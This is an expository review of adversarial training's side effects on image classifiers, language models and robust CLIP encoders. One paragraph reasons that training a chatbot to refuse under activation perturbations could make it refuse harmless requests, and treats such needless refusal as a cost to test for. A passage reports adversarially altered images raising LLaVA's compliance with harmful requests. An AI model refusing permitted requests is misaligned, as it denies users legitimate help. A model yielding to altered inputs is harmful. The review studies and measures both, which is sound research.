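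Raghunathan and colleagues argue more simply that a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist, because people classify images accurately and barely notice small perturbations. Bartoldson and colleagues found a limit to this argument at the maximum perturbation size usually allowed on CIFAR-10. In a small study, people gave the original label to only about 90% of images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the leading network. The other images no longer fitted their labels. A network that always agreed with people would therefore have less than 100% robust accuracy, though it wouldn't have to lose any clean accuracy.

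Even if a good classifier exists, training may fail to find it because data are limited. Raghunathan and colleagues use a linear model with three weights to show how adding correct data can then make a model worse. Suppose the true weights of the first two features are 1 and 0, and the only training example involves just the third feature. A learner that prefers small weights sets the first two to 0. A correctly labelled example is then added in which the first two features are both 1 and the third is 0. The first two weights must now add up to 1, so the learner sets both to ½. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is further away. If the features are uncorrelated and their average squared values on ordinary inputs are 1 and 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. Enough further examples would fix this.

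In their experiments, the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled training images, which fits this account. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that learning a robust classifier can take more data than learning an accurate one, even when a perfectly robust classifier exists.

Another suggestion is that the networks are too simple to be both robust and accurate, an idea that *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) attributes to Nakkiran. Yang and colleagues' results count against this for CIFAR-10. Their adversarially trained network correctly labelled 99.8% of clean training images and about 93% of attacked ones, but only 83.5% of clean test images and 43.5% of attacked ones. It therefore had enough capacity to fit both clean and attacked training images, but it generalized poorly.

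They tried to improve generalization with dropout, which switches off random units during training. With one version of TRADES, this reduced the loss of clean accuracy on images of house numbers from 4.0 points to 2.6, and robust accuracy rose from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, the loss shrank only from 8.3 points to 7.4. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) instead train one copy of a network on clean images and another on attacked ones, and regularly merge their weights. They report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy, but not an end to the trade-off.

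Limited data and imperfect methods therefore seem to explain much of the loss. It is still unclear whether they explain all of it, since no method has removed the loss at the usual ℓ∞ budgets. Two robust networks in Bunzel's list score about 0.4 points higher than their standard counterparts, but the standard results come from separate papers with different training recipes. A standard network trained on the same 300 million generated images that Bartoldson and colleagues used would give a much better estimate of the remaining loss.

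### Which classes lose most

When average accuracy falls by eight points, accuracy on some classes can fall far more. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared a standard and a robust PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each class. The table shows the standard network's two hardest and two easiest classes.

| Class | Clean error, standard | Clean error, robust | Error under attack, robust |
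|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*. Accuracy on the worst class was about 9 points below average in their standard network and about 30 points below in their robust one. Different architectures performed poorly on the same classes, so Benz and colleagues attribute the problem to the data, where cats and dogs share many features.

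The larger gaps could simply result from the lower average accuracy. Robust training roughly tripled the error rate on cats and more than tripled it on cars. Accuracy fell by more percentage points on cats partly because their error rate was higher to begin with.

Xu and colleagues show that robust training can also favour easy classes directly. Suppose a classifier predicts the label from a single number. One class is centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the other on 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The best threshold is −0.34, which gives errors of 4.8% for the compact class and 12.1% for the spread-out one. If an attacker can move each input by up to 1 towards the other class, the best threshold becomes 0.24. On clean data, this threshold lowers the compact class's error to 1.3% but raises the other's to 18.9%. The average error rises by less than two points, but the gap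 between the classes more than doubles. In CIFAR-10, performance on cars also got worse, so this mechanism can explain only part of the pattern.

Croce and colleagues compared ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 networks with one another and found that those with higher average robust accuracy had a smaller relative spread between classes (the standard deviation of the classes' robust accuracies divided by their average). This trend looks opposite to the one Xu and Benz and their colleagues found, but they compared robust networks with standard ones. A standard network has almost no robust accuracy on any class, so the gap between its classes is small. Ordinary adversarial training opens a gap by protecting cars much more than cats, and better training can then narrow it.

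How uneven the classes look also depends on the measure. If the standard deviation across classes stays at 18 points while average robust accuracy rises from 45% to 65%, the relative spread (standard deviation divided by average) falls from 0.40 to 0.28, even though the classes are as far apart in points as before. Relative spread doesn't always fall as robust accuracy rises, though. Croce and colleagues found that one training method, MART, gave a noticeably larger relative spread than other methods with similar robust accuracy.

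Researchers can narrow the gaps between classes, and doing so doesn't always lower average robustness. When Benz and colleagues gave more weight to classes with low accuracy, the worst class in the robust network rose from about 30 points below average to about 10, but average clean accuracy fell from 78.9% to 75% and robust accuracy from 48.8% to 40.2%. Xu and colleagues also trained the harder classes with larger perturbation budgets, which cut the worst class's error under attack from 82.7% to 69.5% and the average error under attack from 56.4% to 52.7%, while the average clean error rose by only 1.5 points. Cats and deer were still the most vulnerable classes in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025), whose method improved results for both but slightly worsened them for some of the stronger classes.

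### Revealing the training data

In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular example was in a network's training set. If a hospital trained a network only on patients with a certain disease, a successful attack would reveal that a person had it. These attacks work because networks usually do better on examples they have trained on.

The simplest attack guesses that an example was in the training set whenever the network labels it correctly. With equal numbers of training and other examples, the attack is right this often:

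50% + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2.

This gives a correct guess 53% of the time for Yang and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network and 58% of the time for their adversarially trained one. If the attacker perturbs the images first, the adversarially trained network's gap grows to 50 points, and the guess is right 75% of the time.

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested six robust training methods, and all six made membership inference easier than standard training did. Two of its attacks were new and exploited how robust networks respond to perturbed inputs. The amount of leakage depended on the perturbation budget, the network's capacity and how well its robustness generalized to new images.

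Croce and colleagues later measured the same risk across RobustBench, using networks' confidence on attacked training and test images. Some robust networks leaked more than the standard one and others leaked less, and leakage was not strongly linked to robust accuracy. The gap between training and test accuracy explained most of the variation, and using confidence worked little better than the simple guess above. This can explain the earlier result, since adversarial training often overfits badly. Many newer methods reduce that overfitting through techniques such as early stopping, so they should also leak less.

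Stronger attacks might change the comparison. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) explains that early attacks used one threshold for every example, and that a separate threshold for each works much better. Some images are easy to classify whether or not the network has trained on them, so high confidence on them is little evidence that it has. But *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA, a leading attack of this kind, loses much of its advantage when developers take ordinary steps against overfitting. If that also holds for robust networks, most of the privacy loss is avoidable.

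### When lower accuracy looks like a benefit

A network that makes more mistakes can score better on measures that divide by its accuracy or its number of errors. In an invented example, two networks each label 1,000 clean images and 1,000 blurred ones. A doctor checks each network's 200 least confident labels on the clean images.

| | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on clean images | 950 | 870 |
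| Correct on blurred images | 700 | 670 |
| Share of clean accuracy kept under blur | 74% | 77% |
| Clean-image mistakes sent to the doctor | 30 of 50 (60%) | 100 of 130 (77%) |
| Clean-image mistakes the doctor never sees | 20 | 30 |

The robust network keeps a larger share of its accuracy on the altered images but labels fewer of them correctly, like the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in Feuer and colleagues' study. Its referrals are misleading in the same way: it sends a larger share of its mistakes to the doctor, partly because it makes 130 mistakes instead of 50, but it also fails to send a larger number of them.

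Researchers could prevent this misreading by reporting the absolute numbers next to the percentages. They could also prevent it by comparing robust networks with standard networks of equal clean accuracy, as Taori and colleagues did.

The same loss of clean accuracy can hide a useful benefit. If a better training method raised the robust network to 950 correct clean images, and the network still kept 77% of its clean accuracy under blur, it would label about 730 blurred images correctly, 30 more than the standard network. Kireev and colleagues found this kind of gain on CIFAR-10-C, using a much smaller budget than usual.

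## Do language and image-text models gain in the same way?

Image classifiers usually lose accuracy on ordinary inputs when researchers make them robust, but two 2019 studies found that similar training made language models more accurate on standard benchmarks, with the largest gains on tasks with few training examples. Models that connect images with text are more like image classifiers. They lose accuracy on most tasks, though their measures of how alike two pictures are match people's judgments more closely.

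### What is a small change to a sentence?

An attacker can lower a pixel value by 1%, but can't change a word by a fraction. The number of changed words is also a poor measure of how much a sentence's meaning has changed. Deleting "not" from "The film is not good" reverses the meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep it. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *FreeLB* that a word's meaning depends on its context, so people have to judge whether an edited sentence should keep its label.

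Researchers usually perturb numbers inside a language model instead of the text itself. The model splits text into words and parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each piece. Adversarial training can perturb these embeddings the way it perturbs an image's pixels. In latent adversarial training, researchers perturb the activations of a later layer.

An attacker who perturbs embeddings can make changes that no text edit could, because a perturbed embedding usually matches no real word. Zhu and colleagues therefore call this attacker strictly stronger than one who edits text, but that is true only if the budget is large enough to turn one word's embedding into another's. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) lets each number in an embedding change by at most 0.00001. The smaller of its two models uses 768 numbers per token, so an embedding can move a Euclidean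 distance of at most 0.0003. Two words' embeddings are normally much further apart than that, so robustness at this budget does not protect against someone who swaps in a synonym.

### Higher accuracy on language benchmarks

Both studies fine-tuned pretrained models, mainly BERT-base (110 million parameters) and RoBERTa-large (356 million), which are very small by today's standards. FreeLB runs PGD on the embeddings. Ordinary adversarial training updates the weights using only the final perturbation, but FreeLB averages the weight gradients from several PGD steps, which adds almost no computation.

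SMART keeps the ordinary loss and adds two penalties. The first is on the largest change in the model's output that a small perturbation can cause. The second, which uses no perturbation, keeps the outputs close to those of a running average of the model's earlier versions.

The table gives results on the development sets of five tasks from the GLUE benchmark. In MNLI and RTE, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence answers a question; in SST-2, whether a film review is positive; and in CoLA, whether a sentence is grammatical. The CoLA score is a correlation multiplied by 100, and the others are accuracies.

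| Task (training examples) | BERT, standard | BERT, SMART | RoBERTa, standard | RoBERTa, FreeLB | RoBERTa, SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (393,000) | 84.5 | 85.6 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| QNLI (108,000) | 91.1 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 95.6 |
| SST-2 (67,000) | 92.9 | 93.0 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 96.9 |
| CoLA (8,500) | 54.7 | 59.1 | 68.0 | 71.1 | 70.6 |
| RTE (2,500) | 63.5 | 71.2 | 86.6 | 88.1 | 92.0 |

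Every score rose, and the largest gains came on the two smallest datasets. On the hidden test sets, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall GLUE score from 78.3 to 79.4 and a RoBERTa ensemble's score from 88.5 to 88.8. SMART's large gain on RTE is less certain, because its single RoBERTa model scored 92.0 on the development set but 87.9 on the test set, slightly below the 88.2 of a standard RoBERTa ensemble.

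SMART also helped with unfamiliar text. On MNLI sentences from sources that weren't in the training data, it raised BERT's accuracy by 1.6 points, compared with 1.1 points on familiar sources. On ANLI, whose examples people wrote to fool language models, it raised RoBERTa's test accuracy from 53.7% to 57.1%. ANLI has three rounds of increasing difficulty. Accuracy fell from 73.8% to 72.4% on the first round but rose from 44.4% to 50.3% on the third.

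Jiang and colleagues also used MNLI examples on which people disagree. Five people had labelled each example, so the researchers compared the model's probabilities with the share of people who chose each label. If three people chose "follows" and two chose "neutral", a model that gave "follows" 70% and "neutral" 28% would score much better than one that gave "follows" 98%. SMART's probabilities were closer to people's labels at every level of agreement, and the improvement was largest where people disagreed most. This suggests that SMART reduces overconfidence on examples where people disagree, but the comparison doesn't measure calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy.

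### Why did accuracy rise?

Jiang and colleagues attribute the gains to less overfitting. A large pretrained model can easily memorize a few thousand examples, and penalizing sudden changes in its output makes this harder. Zhu and colleagues similarly argue that stability near the training examples helps a model generalize, and cite Xu and Mannor's theory.

If overfitting is the problem, other remedies should work too. Jiang and colleagues tested each of SMART's two penalties without the other. One is adversarial, and the other never perturbs the input. On RTE, BERT scored 71.2% with only the adversarial penalty and 70.8% with only the other, a difference of about one answer on a development set of 277 examples. On the much larger MNLI, it scored 85.4% with only the adversarial penalty, 84.8% with only the other, and 84.5% with standard fine-tuning. The adversarial penalty therefore seems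 to matter on MNLI, but on RTE the other penalty works about as well.

To measure stability directly, Zhu and colleagues took sentences that all their models classified correctly and searched for the perturbation that raised the loss most. The table gives the median increase in loss next to each model's score on the whole development set. In MRPC, the task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

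| RoBERTa training | RTE score | RTE loss increase | CoLA score | CoLA loss increase | MRPC score | MRPC loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7 | 0.0005 | 69.9 | 0.0006 | 91.7 | 0.0102 |
| PGD | 87.4 | 0.0005 | 70.8 | 0.0128 | 91.2 | 0.0057 |
| FreeLB | 89.2 | 0.0003 | 71.4 | 0.0001 | 91.2 | 0.0036 |

Zhu and colleagues consider the two measures consistent, but they clearly agree only on RTE. On CoLA, PGD training made the model about twenty times less stable than standard training did, yet its score was higher. On MRPC, both adversarially trained models were more stable but scored half a point lower. Robustness to these perturbations therefore can't be the whole reason for the gains.

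The table also shows that the standard models were already stable on typical sentences. On RTE, a loss increase of 0.0005 lowers the standard model's confidence in the right answer only from about 99.96% to 99.9%. Standard image classifiers, by contrast, fail on almost every image at the usual perturbation budgets.

This difference in budgets may explain much of the contrast with vision. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, the attacker can shift each weak feature by 0.06, twice its average size, so a robust classifier has to drop those features. If the attacker could shift them by only 0.003, a classifier that averages them would still be right 99.65% of the time, so a robust classifier could keep them. Kireev and colleagues found that image classifiers also lose little clean accuracy at small budgets, and Tsipras and colleagues saw clean accuracy rise on handwritten digits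 when training data were scarce. The language studies used both small budgets and small datasets. A fairer comparison would choose budgets that do equal damage to a standard image classifier and a standard language model, and would give both the same number of training examples.

### What happens when researchers make CLIP robust

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into embeddings in a shared space. To classify a photo, CLIP compares the photo's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest phrase. It can therefore sort images into a new set of classes without training images for them, an ability researchers call zero-shot classification. Many chatbots that accept pictures use CLIP's image network to process them.

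An earlier method, TeCoA, fine-tunes the image encoder on attacked ImageNet photos with their labels. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed a method without labels, called FARE, which minimizes

max over ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²,

where φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one. The new encoder has to give an attacked photo nearly the same embedding that the original gave the clean one. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes this as a way to reduce the overfitting seen with TeCoA.

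Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that a small shift in an image's embedding can't change its cosine similarity to any phrase by much. If the embedding has length 10 and moves by 0.5, for example, the similarity changes by at most 0.1. They could therefore put the new encoder into LLaVA, a chatbot that accepts images, without retraining the rest of it. The table gives results with ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255 and 4/255.

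| | CLIP | FARE, 2/255 | FARE, 4/255 | TeCoA, 2/255 | TeCoA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9% | 74.2% | 70.4% | 80.2% | 75.2% |
| Average of 13 other datasets | 73.1% | 67.0% | 61.1% | 60.0% | 54.2% |
| The same 13, attacked at 4/255 | 0.0% | 20.5% | 32.4% | 27.0% | 31.9% |
| Car models | 77.9% | 70.5% | 63.8% | 50.1% | 37.9% |
| Satellite photos | 62.6% | 25.4% | 18.3% | 26.1% | 22.5% |
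| ImageNet-R | 87.9% | 85.5% | 80.2% | 80.1% | 74.3% |
| LLaVA, science questions | 64.5% | 63.4% | 62.3% | 61.1% | 59.9% |
| LLaVA, detecting objects (F1) | 84.5 | 80.8 | 76.3 | 75.9 | 72.2 |

TeCoA raised accuracy on ImageNet, whose labels it trains on, but lowered it the most on other datasets. Both methods did badly on satellite photos, which look very different from ImageNet's images. On the paintings and sculptures of ImageNet-R, none of the robust encoders did better than the original. This conflicts with the large gain by one adversarially trained model in Taori and colleagues' study. CLIP was pretrained on far more varied images than that study's ImageNet classifiers, so adversarial training may have taught it less and erased more of what it had already learned.

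The choice of fine-tuning data explains part of the loss. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model at 1/255 on either all of ImageNet or TinyImageNet, a version with fewer classes and smaller images. The original model averages 65.3% on the 14 other datasets tested in both experiments. FARE averages 54.5% after fine-tuning on TinyImageNet and 61.2% after ImageNet, while TeCoA averages 42.7% and 55.6%, respectively. Fine-tuning on even more varied images might reduce the loss further.

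The last row of the table comes from POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture. Schlarmann and colleagues describe FARE as reducing such hallucinations, but only relative to TeCoA, and both methods scored worse than the original encoder. The F1 score falls when a model misses real objects as well as when it invents absent ones. On a test with 100 questions about objects in the pictures and 100 about absent ones, a model that answers yes to 80 of the first kind and 10 of the second has an F1 of 84. If it answers yes to only 68 of the first kind and still 10 of the second, its F1 is 76. The fall from 84.5 to 76.3 could therefore come entirely from missing more real objects.

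POPE also gives limited evidence on whether robust encoders make LLaVA rely more on spurious cues from context. One part tests LLaVA on absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, such as a fork next to a plate, while another uses absent objects picked at random. If reliance on context increased, LLaVA's score should fall most on the first part. LLaVA scored 3.3 points lower on that part than on the random one with the original encoder, 3.6 points lower with FARE at 2/255, and 3.8 points lower with FARE at 4/255. With TeCoA, the gap stayed between 3 and 3.5 points. Any increase in reliance on context was therefore small, but swapping the backgrounds of the pictures would test this more directly.

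Robust encoders made little difference to how often LLaVA complied with harmful requests when the image was unaltered. It complied with 12 of 40 requests with the original encoder, 13 with FARE and 14 with TeCoA. When an attacker had altered the image by up to 16/255, it complied with 24, 15 and 14 respectively. The robust encoders therefore gave protection against alterations up to four times the largest used in training, though Schlarmann and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed more often.

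### Judging which pictures look alike

The clearest benefit for image-text models is in judging how similar images are. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, used two datasets in which people chose which of two images was more like a reference image. NIGHTS has large synthetic images that differ in things like pose and colour, while BAPPS has small patches of photos with various distortions. They took the cosine similarity between two images' embeddings as the model's judgement and counted how often it agreed with people's.

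| Agreement with people | CLIP | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIGHTS, ViT-B/32 | 85.1% | 91.1% | 91.0% |
| NIGHTS, ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| NIGHTS, ViT-L/14 | 81.7% | 87.2% | 89.1% |
| NIGHTS, ConvNeXt-B | 87.2% | 90.6% | 92.3% |
| BAPPS, ConvNeXt-B | 68.2% | 74.0% | 74.1% |
| NIGHTS, ConvNeXt-B, after training on NIGHTS | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.0% |
| BAPPS, ConvNeXt-B, after training on NIGHTS | 71.2% | 74.9% | 74.7% |

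Both methods improved all four architectures on unattacked images. FARE also improved DINO, an image encoder trained without text, though only from 90.2% to 90.9% on NIGHTS.

The FARE results are good evidence that the perturbations matter, not just the extra training on ImageNet. If the perturbation budget were zero, the original encoder would already minimize FARE's loss, so fine-tuning would change nothing. Random noise might still produce some of the same benefit. Croce and colleagues suggest that the gain comes from suppressing non-robust features. On BAPPS, robust encoders may also benefit from being less sensitive to fine detail, as Yin and colleagues found for image classifiers.

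Training on people's judgements removes the advantage on NIGHTS, as the table shows, so anyone with suitable data could get similar agreement from a standard encoder. On BAPPS, it reduces the advantage from about 6 points to under 4.

An encoder that agrees better with people on these datasets can still do worse at other tasks that depend on similarity. Croce and colleagues tested how well the ConvNeXt encoders could recognise sexual images by finding the most similar picture in a labelled collection. The original encoder detected 91.6% of these images and FARE detected 92.2%, but TeCoA detected 79.0%, even though it agreed with people most often on NIGHTS. Training FARE on NIGHTS lowered its detection rate to 85.0%.

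Representation inversion, which Engstrom and colleagues used on classifiers, also works better with robust CLIP encoders. When inversion started from a grey image, the robust encoder produced a recognisable version of a photo, while the original produced noise. Croce and colleagues could also invert captions, and some of the resulting images showed famous people and paintings that CLIP had memorised. As with the classifiers, readers have to judge these images by eye.

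### Confidence under attack

Lu and colleagues found that attacks usually made standard CLIP less accurate and more confident. Grabinski and colleagues showed that standard image classifiers have the same problem.

One difficulty in correcting this is that CLIP's probabilities depend only on the differences between an image's similarities to the class descriptions. Similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 give the same probabilities as 0.20 and 0.10, although the image matches both descriptions better in the first case. Lu and colleagues convert each similarity s into an amount of evidence,

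α = exp((s + 1) / 0.07),

and add up the evidence for all classes. The total is about four times as large in the first case as in the second. Their method, UCAT, trains CLIP to classify attacked images correctly while keeping both the probabilities and the total evidence close to those for the clean image.

After fine-tuning on TinyImageNet, UCAT averaged 54.2% clean accuracy and 30.6% under AutoAttack across 16 datasets. Without the evidence term, the figures were 43.8% and 28.7%. Matching only the probabilities raised clean accuracy to just 45.0%, so the total evidence seems to matter. Lu and colleagues measure the mismatch between the two distributions with the KL divergence, which depends on their order, and swapping them cut clean accuracy to 36.7%.

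On images attacked with AutoAttack at 2/255, UCAT had a lower calibration error than the other adversarial fine-tuning methods and the highest robust accuracy. Lu and colleagues intend the fine-tuned model to be less certain than the original CLIP on clean images, and some of the extra uncertainty is justified because the fine-tuned model's accuracy on them is ten points lower. Comparing the two models' calibration errors on clean images, after applying temperature scaling to both, would show whether UCAT avoids the underconfidence of many robust classifiers.

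### Larger language models

Adversarial training on embeddings can change a language model's internal workings as well as its accuracy. In Elimadi's experiments with GPT-2 Small, the robust model needed far fewer connections to reproduce nearly all of its behaviour on one task, but it got much worse at another. BERT's gains on benchmarks therefore don't imply that a text-generating model will keep all its abilities.

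Unlike image classifiers, chatbots can also state their confidence in words. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, found that small changes to a prompt could greatly alter this stated confidence, and that common defences mostly failed or made the problem worse. Because they attacked existing models, their results don't show that robust training helps, though it might address this weakness.

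Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests even when its activations change is likely to make it refuse some harmless requests too. If it refuses a harmful request under every change of up to ε in the activations at some layer, it must also refuse any harmless request whose activations at that layer are within ε of the harmful one's. For instance, a question about killing a frozen computer program might be that close to one about killing a person. A larger ε could lead to more of these needless refusals, so a test for them should use harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones.

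## Do the benefits hold when many models are compared at once?

Most studies of side benefits test one or two properties on a few networks, so their results may depend on which networks they include. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues measured nine properties of 326 ImageNet classifiers. In their matched comparison, adversarial training greatly increased shape bias and lowered clean accuracy. It didn't improve calibration, and most of the robust networks handled corrupted images worse.

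### Eleven matched pairs

The 326 models include convolutional networks, transformers and image-text models, but only about a dozen had adversarial training. Hesse and colleagues compared eleven of these with standard networks of the same or nearly the same architecture. The last column of the table counts how many pairs changed in each direction, based on Hesse and colleagues' published scores.

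| Property | Standard | Robust | Significance | Pairs in which the robust network scored higher / lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.82 | 0.74 | p < 0.05 | 0 / 11 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.12 | 0.52 | p < 0.05 | 11 / 0 |
| Corruption robustness | 0.66 | 0.62 | Not significant | 1 / 10 |
| Out-of-domain robustness | 0.60 | 0.63 | Not significant | 6 / 4 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.0056 | 0.0068 | p < 0.2 | 8 / 3 |
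| Class balance | 0.80 | 0.78 | p < 0.1 | 0 / 10 |
| Object focus | 0.94 | 0.93 | Not significant | 2 / 2 |
| Shape bias | 0.29 | 0.72 | p < 0.05 | 11 / 0 |

The ninth property, the number of parameters, is the same for both groups, which leaves eight comparisons. A threshold of p < 0.2 is lenient, since one or two of the eight would pass it by chance even if adversarial training had no effect.

Shape bias is the clearest benefit. It rose by 0.37 to 0.50 in every pair, including the transformers, so the increase that Chen and colleagues found in three older architectures also occurs in newer ones.

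Hesse and colleagues' test showed no significant difference in corruption robustness, but it fell in ten of the eleven pairs. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split this uneven would happen about once in 85 times. The pairs aren't fully independent, because two standard networks appear twice and several robust ones come from the same research group. Still, a small loss seems more likely than no effect.

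Hesse and colleagues also calculate the three robustness scores by dividing accuracy on the altered images by clean accuracy. Multiplying each score by the network's clean accuracy gives the share of altered images the network labels correctly. On corrupted images, this share falls from about 55% for the standard networks to 46% for the robust ones. On out-of-domain images, it falls from about 50% to 47%, even though the robust networks have the higher relative score.

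The out-of-domain score is unstable too. It is the geometric mean of results on five datasets, such as sketches and silhouettes. Two robust ConvNeXt-Ls from different research groups have almost the same clean accuracy, adversarial robustness and shape bias, but one has an out-of-domain score of 0.86 and the other 0.49. A single dataset could produce this gap, since the mean would drop from 0.86 to 0.49 if one of the five scores fell to a sixteenth of its value and the others stayed the same. Whatever the cause, the gap is far larger than the average difference between robust and standard networks.

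Object focus is one minus the background gap on ImageNet-9, so a lower score means more reliance on backgrounds. The small average decrease comes entirely from the two ResNets. The background gap grew from 7% to 12% for the ResNet-50 and from 6% to 9% for the wider ResNet. None of the nine newer robust networks had a larger gap than its standard counterpart. Moayeri and colleagues' evidence that robust training increases reliance on backgrounds came mostly from ResNets, so it may not apply to newer architectures.

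### Why did the calibration benefit disappear?

Grabinski and colleagues reported that robust ImageNet networks were better calibrated than standard ones, but warned that they had too few to generalize. To see why their result differed, Hesse and colleagues repeated the comparison with similar networks: a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a Wide ResNet-50-2. The standard networks had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the robust ones. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the benefit appears in a small pool of models and reverses in a broader one.

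Their other results suggest a different explanation. The same set of reproductions includes five standard ResNets, among them a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, with an average ECE of only 0.04. If that ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 were also the ones in the calibration comparison, the Wide ResNet would need an ECE above 0.6 to bring the average of the three up to 0.27, which is implausible for an ordinary classifier. Hesse and colleagues probably used different weights for at least one of the architectures.

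The main comparison points the same way. It includes both a ResNet-50 and a Wide ResNet-50-2, and in both cases the standard network was better calibrated:

| Calibration error | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0021 | 0.0037 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 0.0023 | 0.0027 |

These numbers are much smaller than an ordinary ECE because they are the geometric mean of the ECE and the adaptive calibration error. The adaptive error is small because it averages over all 1,000 classes, most of which get a probability close to zero. For example, an ECE of 0.04 and an adaptive error of 0.0001 would give 0.002. The change of measure could explain part of the reversal, but not why one set of standard ResNets has an average ECE of 0.04 and another 0.27. The benefit seems to depend on which standard weights the robust networks are compared with, not on how many architectures are compared.

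Hesse and colleagues don't say which weights produced the ECE of 0.27. The standard versions of the three networks in their model list have an average error rate of about 25%, and more accurate weights would have a lower one. ECE can exceed the error rate only when a network is underconfident, so at least one of the networks must have been underconfident.

Label smoothing could cause this. It trains a network to give the correct class a probability of about 90%, for example, instead of 100%, and spreads the rest over the other classes. But it probably isn't the whole explanation. If underconfidence alone gave a ResNet-50 with 76% accuracy an ECE of 0.27, its average confidence would be about 49%, and a training target of 90% is unlikely to lower confidence that much. Some modern training recipes also blend pairs of photos and their labels, which lowers confidence further.

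Other networks in the study show that the training recipe can greatly change calibration. The A1 and A2 recipes, which use long training and a different loss function but no adversarial training, raised the average ECE of the five ResNets from 0.04 to 0.08 and 0.10, respectively. Two standard MNASNets, small networks designed for phones, have calibration errors of 0.0022 and 0.0185 despite differing only moderately in size.

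In the eleven pairs, the average increase in calibration error comes entirely from the three transformers, while the changes in the eight convolutional pairs roughly cancel out. The standard ConvNeXts had errors of 0.0064 to 0.0089, about three to four times those of the standard ResNets, which left more room for a robust version to improve. Hesse and colleagues also didn't apply temperature scaling, which could remove much of the difference between the networks. Their results give no reason to expect better calibration from adversarial training, but they are weak evidence that it makes calibration worse.

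### Networks that only seem robust

A more serious problem is that the study's measure of adversarial robustness gives networks trained with the A1 recipe scores close to those of adversarially trained networks. The measure combines accuracy under FGSM and ten-step PGD, both with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Nineteen A1 networks score 0.47 on average, compared with 0.52 for the adversarially trained networks and 0.12 for standard versions of the same architectures.

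Hesse and colleagues suggest that the recipe moves the decision boundaries further from the data. If so, these networks should also withstand a stronger attack. The appendix reports results with AutoAttack:

| Training | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard networks in the matched pairs | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Adversarially trained networks | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Standard counterparts of the A1 networks | 0.12 | 0.03 |
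| A1 recipe | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| A2 recipe (shorter training) | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| A3 recipe (shortest training) | 0.32 | 0.05 |

The adversarially trained networks score higher under AutoAttack than under the weaker attacks. That can't happen at the same budget, so AutoAttack must have used a smaller one, probably the 4/255 that is customary for ImageNet. This makes the fall in the A1 networks' score even more telling, because they appeared to withstand changes of 8/255 but failed under smaller ones.

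The A1 networks are therefore not robust. They are just hard to attack with FGSM and PGD, probably because the gradients of the usual loss are a poor guide for these attacks. Croce and Hein had found the same weakness in many published defences. A mismatch in losses may contribute, since A1 networks are trained with a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, while the attacks use ordinary cross-entropy.

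Some other gains disappear under AutoAttack. Pretraining without labels and then fine-tuning appeared to raise adversarial robustness from 0.16 to 0.24, but the AutoAttack score stayed at 0.07.

Hesse and colleagues preferred the weaker attacks because AutoAttack reduces nearly all ordinary networks to less than 10% accuracy, which leaves little to compare. This concern is reasonable for a benchmark of ordinary networks, but the low accuracies also mean that most differences in their robustness score are between networks with almost no robustness.

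The choice of attack strongly affects the study's overall ranking. Each model's overall score is a weighted mean of its individual scores, each expressed as a number of standard deviations from the average model. Under AutoAttack, the average robustness is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.03, so a network that scores 0.72 is almost 23 standard deviations above average. Switching from FGSM and PGD to AutoAttack raises the overall score of one adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B from 0.36 to 1.45, and increases the number of adversarially trained models in the top five from zero to five.

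### What can a correlation across 326 models show?

Hesse and colleagues also calculated rank correlations across the whole pool. These show whether models that rank higher on one property tend to rank higher on another.

| Property | Rank correlation with adversarial robustness | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.44 | < 0.01 |
| Corruption robustness | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| Out-of-domain robustness | −0.08 | 0.15 |
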